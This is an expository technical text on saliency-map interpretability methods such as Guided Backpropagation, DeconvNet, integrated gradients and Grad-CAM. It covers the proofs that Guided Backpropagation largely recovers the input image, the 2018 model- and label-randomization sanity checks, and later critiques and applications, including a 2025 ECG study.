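The network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. (Nie and colleagues call it a three-layer network because they count the input.) Write the image $x$ as one long list of pixel values, and write $\|x\|$ for its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Each of the $N$ filters has $p$ weights and is applied to $J$ patches of the image. The matrix $D_j$ cuts out patch $j$, so that $y^{(j)} = D_j x$, and its transpose $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place in an otherwise empty image. The logit of class $k$ is

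$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}\big)$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_{ij,k}$ is the weight that connects this filter at patch $j$ to class $k$. Every entry of every filter, and every $V_{ij,k}$, is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. The image stays fixed, so the randomness comes only from the weights.

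To compute the GBP map, start at the logit and go backward. The unit for filter $i$ at patch $j$ receives the signal $V_{ij,k}$. The backward ReLU discards the signal if it is negative, and the forward state blocks it if the filter did not respond to the patch. Whatever gets through multiplies the filter, so patch $j$ receives the total

$$r_{j,k} = \sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)}>0\big]\,\max(0,V_{ij,k})\,w^{(i)}$$

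Each total goes back to the place its patch came from, and the map is their sum $\sum_j D_j^T r_{j,k}$, rescaled for display. For a single patch, $r_{j,k}$ adds $N$ independent random vectors with the same distribution, so with many filters it is close to $N$ times their mean. The weights $V$ and the filters $w$ are independent of each other, so this mean is the product of two simpler means.

The first is the mean of $\max(0,V)$. Half of the draws become zero and the other half average $0.798c$, so the mean is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.399c$.

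The second is the mean of the filter term, where a filter that does not respond counts as zero. For every filter there is an equally likely mirror image with all its signs reversed, and exactly one of the two responds to a given patch. The filters that respond therefore all lean towards the patch. To find out by how much, split each filter into a component along the direction of the patch, $u = y/\|y\|$, and components at right angles to it. Since a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, these components are independent. Whether the filter responds depends only on the sign of the component along $u$. The other components are as often positive as negative and average out, while the one along $u$ has the same mean as $\max(0,V)$:

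$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Multiplying the two means gives the expected contribution of one filter to one patch, $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,y/\|y\|$. This vector points in the direction of the patch. It is not random and does not depend on the class $k$. Maps for different classes use different sets of positive weights, but each set is a random sample from the same distribution, so with enough filters the averages agree.

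An early version of the proof made both means twice as large as they should be, because it averaged over only the positive draws and left out the half that a ReLU sets to zero. Their product was therefore four times too large, which makes no difference after rescaling. Nie and colleagues later corrected the proof, and they thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in it.

### One patch in numbers

Suppose a patch has just two pixels, $y = (3,4)$, and $c=1$. The patch has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Since $1/(2\pi)$ is about 0.159, each filter contributes 0.159 · (0.6, 0.8) on average, or about (0.095, 0.127). The patch (0.3, 0.4) is a tenth as bright but has the same direction, so each filter's average contribution is the same.

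Theorem 1 states that the GBP map is approximately $x$. The derivation gives this result, up to scale, only if all patches have about the same length. Without that assumption, putting the patches back in place gives pixel $t$ the value

$$s(t) \;\propto\; x_t \sum_{j\,:\,t\in\text{patch } j}\frac{1}{\|y^{(j)}\|}$$

which is the pixel's own value times a factor that is large in dark regions and small in bright ones. Photographs have both, so the map is strictly speaking an image with its brightness evened out. It is still easy to recognize. Neighbouring pixels share most of their patches, so their factors are nearly equal, and the edges and textures survive. "Image recovery" is a fair name for this, although the theorem's formula $s(x)\approx x$ promises more than the derivation delivers for a real photograph.

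### How many filters it takes

The argument needs enough filters for the average filter term to be close to its expected value. Nie and colleagues use a statistical bound to show that, ignoring some slowly growing factors, $N$ on the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep the average within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that value with high probability. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has $p=27$ weights, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1, which is a quarter of the expected value's length when $c=1$ (0.4). The first layer of VGG-16 has only 64 such filters, but the bound is a worst case, so fewer filters may be enough in practice.

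A fully connected layer is the extreme case in which a single patch covers the whole image. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so by the same formula the layer would need some 15 million hidden units. Nie and colleagues therefore predicted that GBP would reproduce the image in a random convolutional network but fail in a random fully connected one of any practical size.

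They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. The convolutional network had 256 filters of 7×7 pixels, which moved two pixels at a time, and the fully connected network had 4,096 hidden units. GBP produced a recognizable cat for the convolutional network and noise for the fully connected one. They then varied the number of filters and hidden units, shrinking the image to 64×64 pixels for the fully connected network to save computation. More filters or hidden units improved the picture, but even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

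The bound for a single patch cannot explain that comparison. A 7×7 colour filter has 147 weights, so 64 filters give fewer than one per value in the patch, while 70,000 units for a small image of 12,288 values give almost six per value. The convolutional network benefits from overlapping patches. Each pixel lies in about 12 patches, each patch has its own weights $V$, and the random errors from different patches partly cancel. A rough calculation that includes the overlap gives both networks about the same ratio of image to noise at a single pixel. The convolutional network's picture may have looked better simply because it had 12 times as many pixels, and the eye averages over neighbouring pixels.

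The general point about local connections still holds. As images get larger, a fully connected network needs more hidden units to maintain the same quality, but a convolutional network does not need more filters.

### Why the gradient and DeconvNet give noise

The same two means determine what the other methods do in this network. The plain gradient keeps the sign of $V$, so the signal from above has mean zero. DeconvNet discards negative signals but averages over all filters, whether or not they responded, and the mean of all filters is zero.

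| Method | Mean signal from above | Mean filter term | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u$ | 0 |
| DeconvNet | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | 0 | 0 |
| GBP | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,u$ | $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,u$ |

Because the expected contribution is zero, only random scatter remains. Theorem 2 states that with many filters, the gradient and DeconvNet maps are both approximately Gaussian noise, and the maps of the tabby in the random network looked like noise. Noise is the correct result for the gradient, because the derivative of a random function should look random. DeconvNet produces noise for a different reason, and a small change to the network is enough to make it produce a picture instead.

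That change is a max-pooling layer between the ReLU and the logits. DeconvNet now sends each signal back only to the position its switch recorded, where the filter's output was largest in the pooling window. That output is usually positive, meaning the filter responded there. The switches thus supply the condition $w\cdot y>0$ that was missing from DeconvNet's rule, and DeconvNet's map takes the same form as GBP's. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to the random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognizable cat, while the other two maps hardly changed. This explains why DeconvNet needed switches to produce sharp structure, as Springenberg and colleagues had found.

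The match is imperfect because pooling has to select a position in every window, even when the filter responds nowhere in it. DeconvNet then pastes in a filter that did not respond. If the four positions of a 2×2 window were independent, this would happen in one of every 16 windows. It must happen more often, because neighbouring patches overlap and a filter tends to be off for all of them together. Pooling also drops many positions where a filter did respond, but this does less harm because it adds no wrong contributions. Adding filters brings GBP arbitrarily close to its expected value but does not remove DeconvNet's errors. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the odd texture in DeconvNet pictures.

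### Deeper networks

In a deep network, the signal that reaches the first layer has passed through every layer above, so it is no longer a single weight $V$. According to Proposition 1, these signals are still approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero when the weights are random, so the argument for the shallow network would also apply. Whether a unit in the second layer is on depends on a sum of many inputs. Any one input makes little difference to the sum, so the proof omits that input and treats its weight as independent of whether the unit is on.

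This shortcut contradicts Theorem 1. A single weight in a first-layer filter also has little effect on whether the filter responds to a patch, but the recovered image is the sum of these small effects over many filters. Applying the same shortcut to the first layer would make the expected GBP map zero. In the upper layers, the proof leaves out a positive bias in the signals that return to units that were active in the forward pass, and this bias is stronger for more active units. The signals therefore do not have mean zero under GBP, contrary to the proposition.

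The error works in the conclusion's favour, because the most active filters at a patch are those that most resemble it, so extra weight on them should make the recovered patch clearer. This is consistent with the experiment on a random VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, in which GBP and DeconvNet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph and the gradient map was noise. Nie and colleagues got similar results from ResNet-50, apart from a grid-like texture. They attributed the texture to the network's skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but left the analysis to others. Later proofs do without the Gaussian assumption.

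### Trained networks

People use saliency maps on trained networks, but Theorem 1 does not apply to these networks because their weights are neither random nor independent. For them, Nie and colleagues make two observations instead.

Trained filters cover only some directions in the space of possible patches. Random filters point in all directions, so about half of them respond to any given patch. If all the filters lie within a narrow cone, patches on the opposite side activate none of them, and the forward ReLU blocks those patches. Nie and colleagues call such a region a "dead zone". Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch of clear sky will probably be blocked, and later layers remove further patterns. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery because the GBP map contains only the patches that still have an active path to the logit.

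Their other observation is meant to explain why the class makes no difference. They picked two neurons at random from the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and plotted histograms of the weights leading into each. Both histograms looked like narrow bell curves and were very similar. They inferred that GBP maps for any two neurons in this layer are nearly the same. The backward ReLU leaves only positive signals at these neurons, so the map for any logit is a positively weighted average of their maps. Because those maps are nearly identical, the average is nearly the same whichever class the logit represents.

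The last step is sound, but the inference from the histograms is weak. A histogram shows which values the weights take, but not which inputs they belong to. In the three-unit network from the comparison of ReLU rules, the combinations $h_1-h_2$ and $-h_1+h_2$ have the same active coefficients, 1 and −1, so their histograms are identical, but GBP gives (2,1) for one and (1,2) for the other. Similar histograms would be enough in a random network, where the arrangement of the weights is unrelated to the filters below, but training links the two. Two neurons are also a small sample of a layer with 4,096.

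An experiment with partly trained networks supports the same conclusion better. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, the GBP map lost more of the background. From the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block onward, the map stayed almost the same, whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights. Fully connected layers turn detected patterns into class scores, so a network cannot classify anything when their weights are random. A map that barely changes when they are trained cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

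They also did the reverse, and randomized one layer while they kept the trained weights everywhere else.

| Layer with random weights | GBP map |
|---|---|
| First layer of block 1 | Blurry |
| First layer of block 3 | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of block 5 | Clean, without the background |

The early convolutional layers thus affect the map most. Other researchers turned this kind of randomization into a general test in the same year.

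Both experiments are evidence against the paper's strongest claims. Its abstract calls GBP and DeconvNet "unrelated to the network decisions", and the paper says elsewhere that they only recover the image. But if the trained convolutional filters determine which patches survive, the map does depend on the trained model. A map that keeps the cat and drops the wall behind it reflects something the network learned about images. It shows which patterns got through the convolutional layers, but not how the network weighed them.

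A comparison with an edge detector supports the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues subtracted from each pixel the value of its left neighbour, which requires no network, and compared the results with GBP maps from the trained VGG-16 for three images. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked every change in brightness from left to right, while GBP left out some of those in the background, presumably because of training. They made the comparison by eye and did not measure how much of the GBP map an edge detector could account for.

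### Class sensitivity

In one of two further experiments on whether the maps respond to the class, Nie and colleagues compared each method's maps for two random logits on 10,000 images. The gradient maps were much further apart than those of GBP or DeconvNet, both in the trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the distance was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for GBP, which they took as a sign that GBP trades some class sensitivity for cleaner maps.

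The small distances are good evidence against GBP, but the large distances are much weaker evidence for the gradient. The logits of a random network do not represent classes, yet the gradient maps for two of them are still far apart because they are different samples of noise. Two unrelated noise maps, each scaled to length 1, are about 1.41 apart, and two maps that correctly highlighted different objects would be about as far apart. A large distance therefore shows that a map depends on the weights of the chosen logit, but not that the bright pixels matter for the class.

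The other experiment used an adversarial example, an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same tiny amount, whichever increases the network's error. The trained VGG-16 then labelled the panda a "busby", a tall fur hat. Because the label and the intermediate layers' activations had changed, Nie and colleagues reasoned that a map of the network's decision should change drastically, while a copy of the image should stay the same. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the GBP and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

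This result comes from one image, and again it is stronger evidence about GBP than about the gradient. A gradient map may change because the network now classifies the image as a hat, or just because the map is unstable under small changes to the pixels. Adding random noise of the same size, which would probably have left the label unchanged, could have distinguished these explanations. GBP's result is not ambiguous in this way, because its map of the altered photograph shows a panda as the explanation for "busby".

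Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the gradient map highlights the pixels that matter for a decision. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) report an experiment that gives a reason to doubt this. They covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random pixels, then trained a convolutional network on the images. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy did not change significantly, but the gradient maps still marked the corner. The gradient may well be accurate here, since changing those pixels could shift the logit a little. If so, it measures sensitivity, and a pixel can affect a logit without having anything to do with the object.

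### An attempt to escape the theorem

Kim and colleagues broadened the result when they cited it, writing that GBP and DeconvNet had been proven to do partial image recovery unrelated to a network's decisions. The proof covers only random networks. The claim of partial recovery in trained networks is based on the histograms and experiments.

Their own method, RectGrad, is a stricter version of GBP. At each ReLU with activation $a$, it passes the signal $R$ only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold τ:

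$$T = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[a R>\tau]$$

Activations are never negative, so with τ = 0 the condition holds exactly when $a$ and $R$ are both positive, which is the GBP rule. Kim and colleagues set τ separately in each layer, at a chosen percentile of the products, and multiplied the final map by the input. They argued that the proof does not apply to RectGrad because the product of activation and gradient is not Gaussian and the threshold varies from layer to layer.

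The point about the product cannot be right, because the product is no more Gaussian at τ = 0, where RectGrad follows the GBP rule and recovers the image as GBP does. The remaining explanation is the threshold, whose effect depends on its setting. With the threshold between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed and resembled GBP maps multiplied by the input, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. The maps narrowed to the object only above the 80th percentile, and at very high settings they narrowed to details such as the spots on a butterfly's wing. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for their comparisons and reported that RectGrad's maps, unlike GBP's, were sensitive to the class under adversarial attack.

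Even so, a method outside a theorem's assumptions may still have the fault the theorem describes. Leon Sixt, who had found the error in the proof, later examined RectGrad, GBP and several other methods with Granz and Landgraf. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), they found that RectGrad's maps, too, are independent of the weights in a network's later layers.

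## The 2018 tests that randomize the model or its labels

Nie and colleagues explained how GBP could produce a recognizable image of a cat from a network with random weights, but their proof covered only one kind of network and three methods. Later in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the same idea into a test for any saliency method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network's weights store what it has learned, and replacing them with random numbers leaves it unable to classify anything. A map that explains what the network learned should therefore change.

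### The procedures

The parameter randomization test has two versions. Cascading randomization works down from the top of the network:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the logits, with random values. Compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no trained layer is left.
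4. Compare each of these maps with the first one.

The networks in the middle of this series have trained lower layers and random upper layers. Nie and colleagues made similar networks by loading the trained weights of VGG-16 only up to a chosen layer.

The other version randomizes each layer separately and keeps the trained weights in all the others. This isolates each layer's effect, whereas in a cascade, a change in the saliency map at the fifth step could come from the fifth layer alone or from all five together.

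The label randomization test leaves training in place but removes what there is to learn:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may have the label 8.
2. Train a network on the shuffled set until it gets more than 95% of the training images right.
3. Train a network of the same design on the true labels.
4. Compare the two networks' maps for the same test images.

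The network trained on randomized labels can reach 95% accuracy on its training images only by memorizing them individually, and it does no better than chance on new images. The network trained on the true labels sees the same images but can learn how they relate to their labels. If a method gives the same maps for both networks, its maps cannot reveal that relationship.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with a top-5 accuracy of 93.9%. Because the network's layers are grouped into blocks with filters of several sizes, they randomized it one block at a time, in 17 steps. They also used two small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). One had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a test accuracy of 99.2%. The other was fully connected, with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units,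 and reached 98.7% on the digits. The label test used only these small networks. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve with its tails cut off), and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

### When two maps count as the same

The comparison needs a measure of similarity, and Adebayo and colleagues used four.

Two of the measures are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. The signed version ranks a strongly negative pixel at the bottom, while the other takes absolute values first and so ranks it as high as a strongly positive one.

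The third measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of two images $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean in the window, σ² is the variance, and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance. The small constants prevent division by zero. The whole image's score is the average over all windows, which were five pixels wide in these experiments.

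The fourth is the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG). HOG divides each map into 16×16-pixel cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell. These gradients are changes in brightness across the picture, not derivatives of a logit. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for the ImageNet maps, because both measures suit natural images.

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose a map has the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomization and (−4, 3, −2, 1) afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values and −1 for the signed values. If half the signs in a large map flipped at random, the signed correlation would be near 0 and the absolute correlation would still be 1. In both cases, a heat map of absolute values would look the same before and after. Shifting a thin outline by one pixel can also greatly reduce the rank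 correlation, since most bright pixels now coincide with dark ones. The shift hardly affects HOG, because most of the outline stays in the same cells and runs in the same direction.

To learn what counts as a low score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. For IG it was within 0.005, and the highest average between two noise images was 0.078, on HOG. A score well above these values therefore means that two maps have something in common, but it may only be the image. Two maps that both contain the outline of the same bird will score high whether or not they explain anything, and a comparison with noise cannot show how much of the score comes from that outline.

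### What changed and what stayed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. GBP failed them, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the GBP map by the Grad-CAM map.

| Method | Weights randomized from the top | Labels shuffled before training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| IG | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
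| GBP | Little change | Little change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Little change | Little change |

In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied GBP to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They made one map with the trained network and another with all of its weights randomized, and called the two "virtually indistinguishable". We would expect something similar from Nie and colleagues' theorem, since random filters are enough for GBP to reproduce an image. A doctor could not tell from either map whether the network could estimate age.

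However, the original experiments overstated the case against GBP. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) used GBP to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The maps had to depend on the model for this comparison, though they did not have to distinguish classes, so the paper includes its own parameter randomization test. In that test, GBP did depend on the weights. Sixt and colleagues also got GBP maps that differed from the 2018 ones, and confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the GBP and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for early layers. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected the GBP experiments and kept their conclusions.

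The bug also explains the conflict with Nie and colleagues, who had found that randomizing the first layer of VGG-16 blurred the GBP map. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a follow-up by Adebayo and others, makes the narrower claim that in a cascade on VGG-16, the GBP and DeconvNet maps were invariant to the weights of the higher layers, both visually and on similarity measures. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes the GBP maps in the 2018 cascade as becoming noisier but keeping clear edges to the end. So GBP does respond to the weights, but mostly to those in the lower layers.

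Whether IG passes the model randomization test depends on the similarity measure. The bird in one test image was still visible in its IG map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of the maps' absolute values all stayed fairly high, but the rank correlation of their signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird's outline stays visible because IG multiplies its averaged gradient by the pixel values, which randomization doesn't change.

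A linear model is the simplest example of this. Its gradient is the weight vector $w$, so random weights give white noise. With a black baseline, IG gives pixel $i$ the score $x_iw_i$, so the IG map is the image with each pixel multiplied by a random weight. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value, an error that would violate completeness but doesn't change how the map looks.) A black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Most of each MNIST image is black, so the digit stands out in the IG map even when the network has only memorized shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

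### The edge detector

An edge detector uses no trained model, so neither test can affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for images of a junco (a small bird), corn and a wheaten terrier with saliency maps from Inception v3, and found it strikingly similar to some of the maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches, and their maps also changed least under randomization.

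A related experiment computed new maps after setting everything in an image except its edges to zero. The GBP and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as they had for the full image, so their appearance evidently depends mostly on edges.

This matters because viewers tend to judge a map by whether it shows the object. Someone who knows that the label is "junco" and sees the outline of a bird will readily conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape, but an edge detector draws the same outline without recognizing anything. Adebayo and colleagues described this as a risk of confirmation bias. In an experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, participants judged models from their labels and saliency maps. They firmly rejected a model with a randomized top layer because its labels were wrong, and rarely because of its maps.

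The evidence against GBP comes from the randomization tests, not from its maps' resemblance to an edge detector's output. A network might really classify birds by their outlines, and a correct map would then consist of edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls GBP and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors", which goes a little too far, because in Nie and colleagues' comparison GBP omitted some background edges that a plain edge detector marked. The comparison shows that a clear outline of the object is no evidence that a map is correct.

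Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a small network to explain why edges appear in saliency maps. The network applies one filter across the image, passes each response through a ReLU, and sums the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on the filter weights and on which nearby positions have an active ReLU. It is constant in a uniform area, where all positions are in the same state, and changes near an edge, where the pattern of active positions changes.

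One row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the brightness values be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and let the filter respond at each position with the right neighbour's value minus twice the left neighbour's. In the dark part the response is −1 and in the bright part it is −5, so the ReLU is off in both. At the two positions next to the step, the response is 5 − 2 = 3, and the ReLU is on. The derivatives of the output are then

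$$(0,\,0,\,-2,\,-2,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,0)$$

The map marks the step and nothing else, although the filter has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues presented this analysis as support for their experiments, but it explains only part of them. The row of numbers is a gradient map, and the gradient is the method that passed. Since the output is a plain sum, every ReLU receives the signal 1 from above, so the backward ReLU has no negative signal to discard and GBP gives the same map as the gradient. Explaining why GBP fails where the gradient passes requires a network with backward signals of both signs, as in Nie and colleagues' proof.

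### What failing and passing mean

The logic of the tests is easiest to state in symbols. Let $E(x,\theta)$ be the map for image $x$ when the network has weights θ, and let θ′ be random weights. If

$$E(x,\theta)\approx E(x,\theta')$$

then nobody can tell from the map which of the two networks produced it. It follows that nobody can use the map to answer a question whose answer differs between them. According to Adebayo and colleagues, such a map is no help to someone who wants to debug the model, spot unusual examples in the data, or understand how the model learned to get from an input to an output.

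A map that ignores the weights may still be useful for some purposes, because it could carry information about the architecture, which the trained and random networks share. Researchers had already found that convolutional networks with no training beyond being fitted to a single image can remove noise or fill in missing parts, so the architecture alone has a substantial effect on how a network handles images. Adebayo and colleagues accepted such a map for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, but few people who ask why a network chose "junco" are asking about its architecture.

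Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose someone computes the gradient map and then rearranges its pixels in a fixed, scrambled order. The scrambled map has its scores in the wrong places, but it depends on every weight that the gradient depends on, so it changes when the weights change and passes a pixel-by-pixel comparison just as the gradient does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* therefore describes the check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. There is also no natural threshold for how much a map must change to pass, as the results for IG show.

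Researchers soon began to design methods with the tests in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) proposed computing a map for every possible label, then removing pixels that are less relevant to the chosen label than to another. This makes the map depend more on the chosen label and may well improve it. But passing the two tests cannot establish that the remaining pixels are the ones the network used.

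The parameter test is now a standard check, known as the Model Parameter Randomisation Test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) call it highly recognised in the field in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, though they also propose changes to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) had argued that the choice of tasks confounded the original results. Sarpong and Commey, in their 2026 checklist for reporting attributions, list GBP's insensitivity to the weights as an empirical finding rather than a theorem. They conclude that such a map cannot, by itself, support strong claims about how a particular model reasons.

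### Guided Backpropagation in a 2025 heart study

Researchers have nevertheless continued to use GBP to interpret trained networks. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a network for a heart disorder in which an extra electrical connection links the upper and lower chambers. Doctors can destroy the connection with a catheter, but they first need to know where it is. The network uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads, to estimate which of 24 regions of the heart contains the connection.

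Ragonesi and colleagues trained three versions of the network on 8,842 simulated ECGs, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart. They interpreted a version that treats the ECG as an image, with 200 time steps along one side and the 12 leads along the other. Its accuracy is 95.03%. For the ECGs it classified correctly, they computed GBP, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps. They noted that GBP does not focus on any specific class and relied on Grad-CAM to supply that focus. They ranked the leads by each one's share of the total absolute Guided Grad-CAM score across all 12, and V2, a chest lead, came first.

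The expert who had generated the simulated data inspected the maps for a physiological interpretation, and the maps highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that the disorder is known to alter. The ranking of the leads also agreed with an earlier study of the same data, which had found that V2 was the lead most sensitive to the position of the connection. From these two checks, Ragonesi and colleagues concluded that the network locates the connection from physiologically meaningful signals, and they took the agreement on V2 as a sign that it had not learned spurious correlations. They did not randomize the weights or the labels, and they did not cite Adebayo and colleagues.

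Neither of their checks can replace those tests. An expert checking a map for the altered part of a heartbeat is in much the same position as a viewer checking one for the outline of a bird. That part of the recording contains steep rises and falls, which a map that mainly reproduces its input would also highlight. The agreement on V2 is better evidence because it comes from a separate analysis, but V2 could also rank first because its signal is large, as signals from chest leads often are. Ragonesi and colleagues cautioned that the position of the heart and electrodes in their one subject might partly explain V2's prominence.

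They also wrote that no formal mathematical framework validates the physiological significance of such maps, so expert evaluation is necessary. The parameter test requires no such framework. The network has only three convolutional layers, and randomizing them takes no new training. If V2 still came first with random weights, the ranking would be weak evidence of what the network had learned. A change in the ranking would at least show that it depended on training.

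## What the randomization tests can and cannot show, 2018–2026

Criticism of the randomization tests began before their best-known version appeared. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of IG, replied in a short note that, for IG, the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had compared the maps. Their reply covers only IG on MNIST digits. They argued only that the experiment had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, and did not try to show that the methods are trustworthy.

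### Multiplying by the input

Randomizing a model's weights changes the averaged gradients in integrated gradients but not the pixel values that multiply them. A linear model with four pixels and a black baseline shows how much these unchanged pixel values can mask the change in the gradients.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Trained weights | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
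| Random weights | −1 | 2 | −3 | 4 |
| IG, trained | 0 | 0 | 2 | −9 |
| IG, random | 0 | 0 | −3 | 36 |

The two sets of weights rank the pixels in opposite orders by absolute value, giving a rank correlation of −1. The two IG maps rank them in the same order by absolute value, giving a correlation of 1, because the black pixels score zero in both maps and the fourth pixel is bright enough to come first under either set of weights. If we keep the signs, the correlation between the IG maps is −1.

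Sundararajan and Taly measured both effects. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and they showed with random positive vectors that shared zeros alone push the rank correlation up: when half the entries are zero in both vectors, it already exceeds 0.8. One can work out the curve. If a fraction $z$ of the entries are zero in both vectors and the others are unrelated, the correlation is approximately

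$$\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

which is 0.86 for $z=0.5$ and 0.98 for $z=0.8$. The workshop paper's correlations of nearly 1 for IG would therefore have come out much the same for any two networks.

They then left out the black pixels and averaged over 50 images. The correlation of absolute values now fell sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer's weights, but it levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why, they multiplied the images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424. The remaining correlation therefore came from the brightness of the image, which is a factor in both maps. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero.

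They also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colours. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the cascade went on, and the trained network's scores covered whole strokes while the randomized networks' scores were broken up. Finally, they observed that the scores in a map add up to less and less as the weights are replaced. This is weaker evidence because completeness ties that total to the logit. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 will give small logits, which anyone can see by running the network without making a map.

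The signed result, which Adebayo and colleagues also found in their later paper, shows that IG scores depend on the weights, but not whether a person can see that dependence. The outline of the digit is still visible in a two-colour map, and a viewer would have to know which strokes should be positive to notice that something was wrong. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference.

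*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) isolates the factor more cleanly by removing it. The paper compares ordinary IG with the averaged gradient alone under cascading randomization of an Inception network. The ordinary maps kept the structure of the image throughout. The averaged gradients looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was little more than half that of the ordinary maps. A test with shuffled labels on MNIST showed the same contrast. Yet the rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions after the first step, as we would expect if they differ only in how much of the image they retain. The samples were small (ten images), but the effect follows from the formula, so the experiment mainly shows how large it is.

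They found no such contrast in text, using BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify short passages as positive or negative. After randomization, the explanations became unrelated to the original ones, both with and without the factor. The entries of a word's embedding vector don't form a visible pattern, and users add up their scores to get one score per word, so positive and negative parts cancel. IG's poor results in 2018 therefore concern its use on images, where a reader can recognize the input in the output.

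Without the factor, however, the averaged gradients no longer add up to the change in output. In the one-ReLU example from 2017, the average slope is 1/2, but the output rises by 1. The averaged gradients measure how strongly the output responds per unit of brightness, while IG measures how much of the change each pixel accounts for. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at both maps, which seems right, since a shape that appears only in the multiplied map probably comes from the picture.

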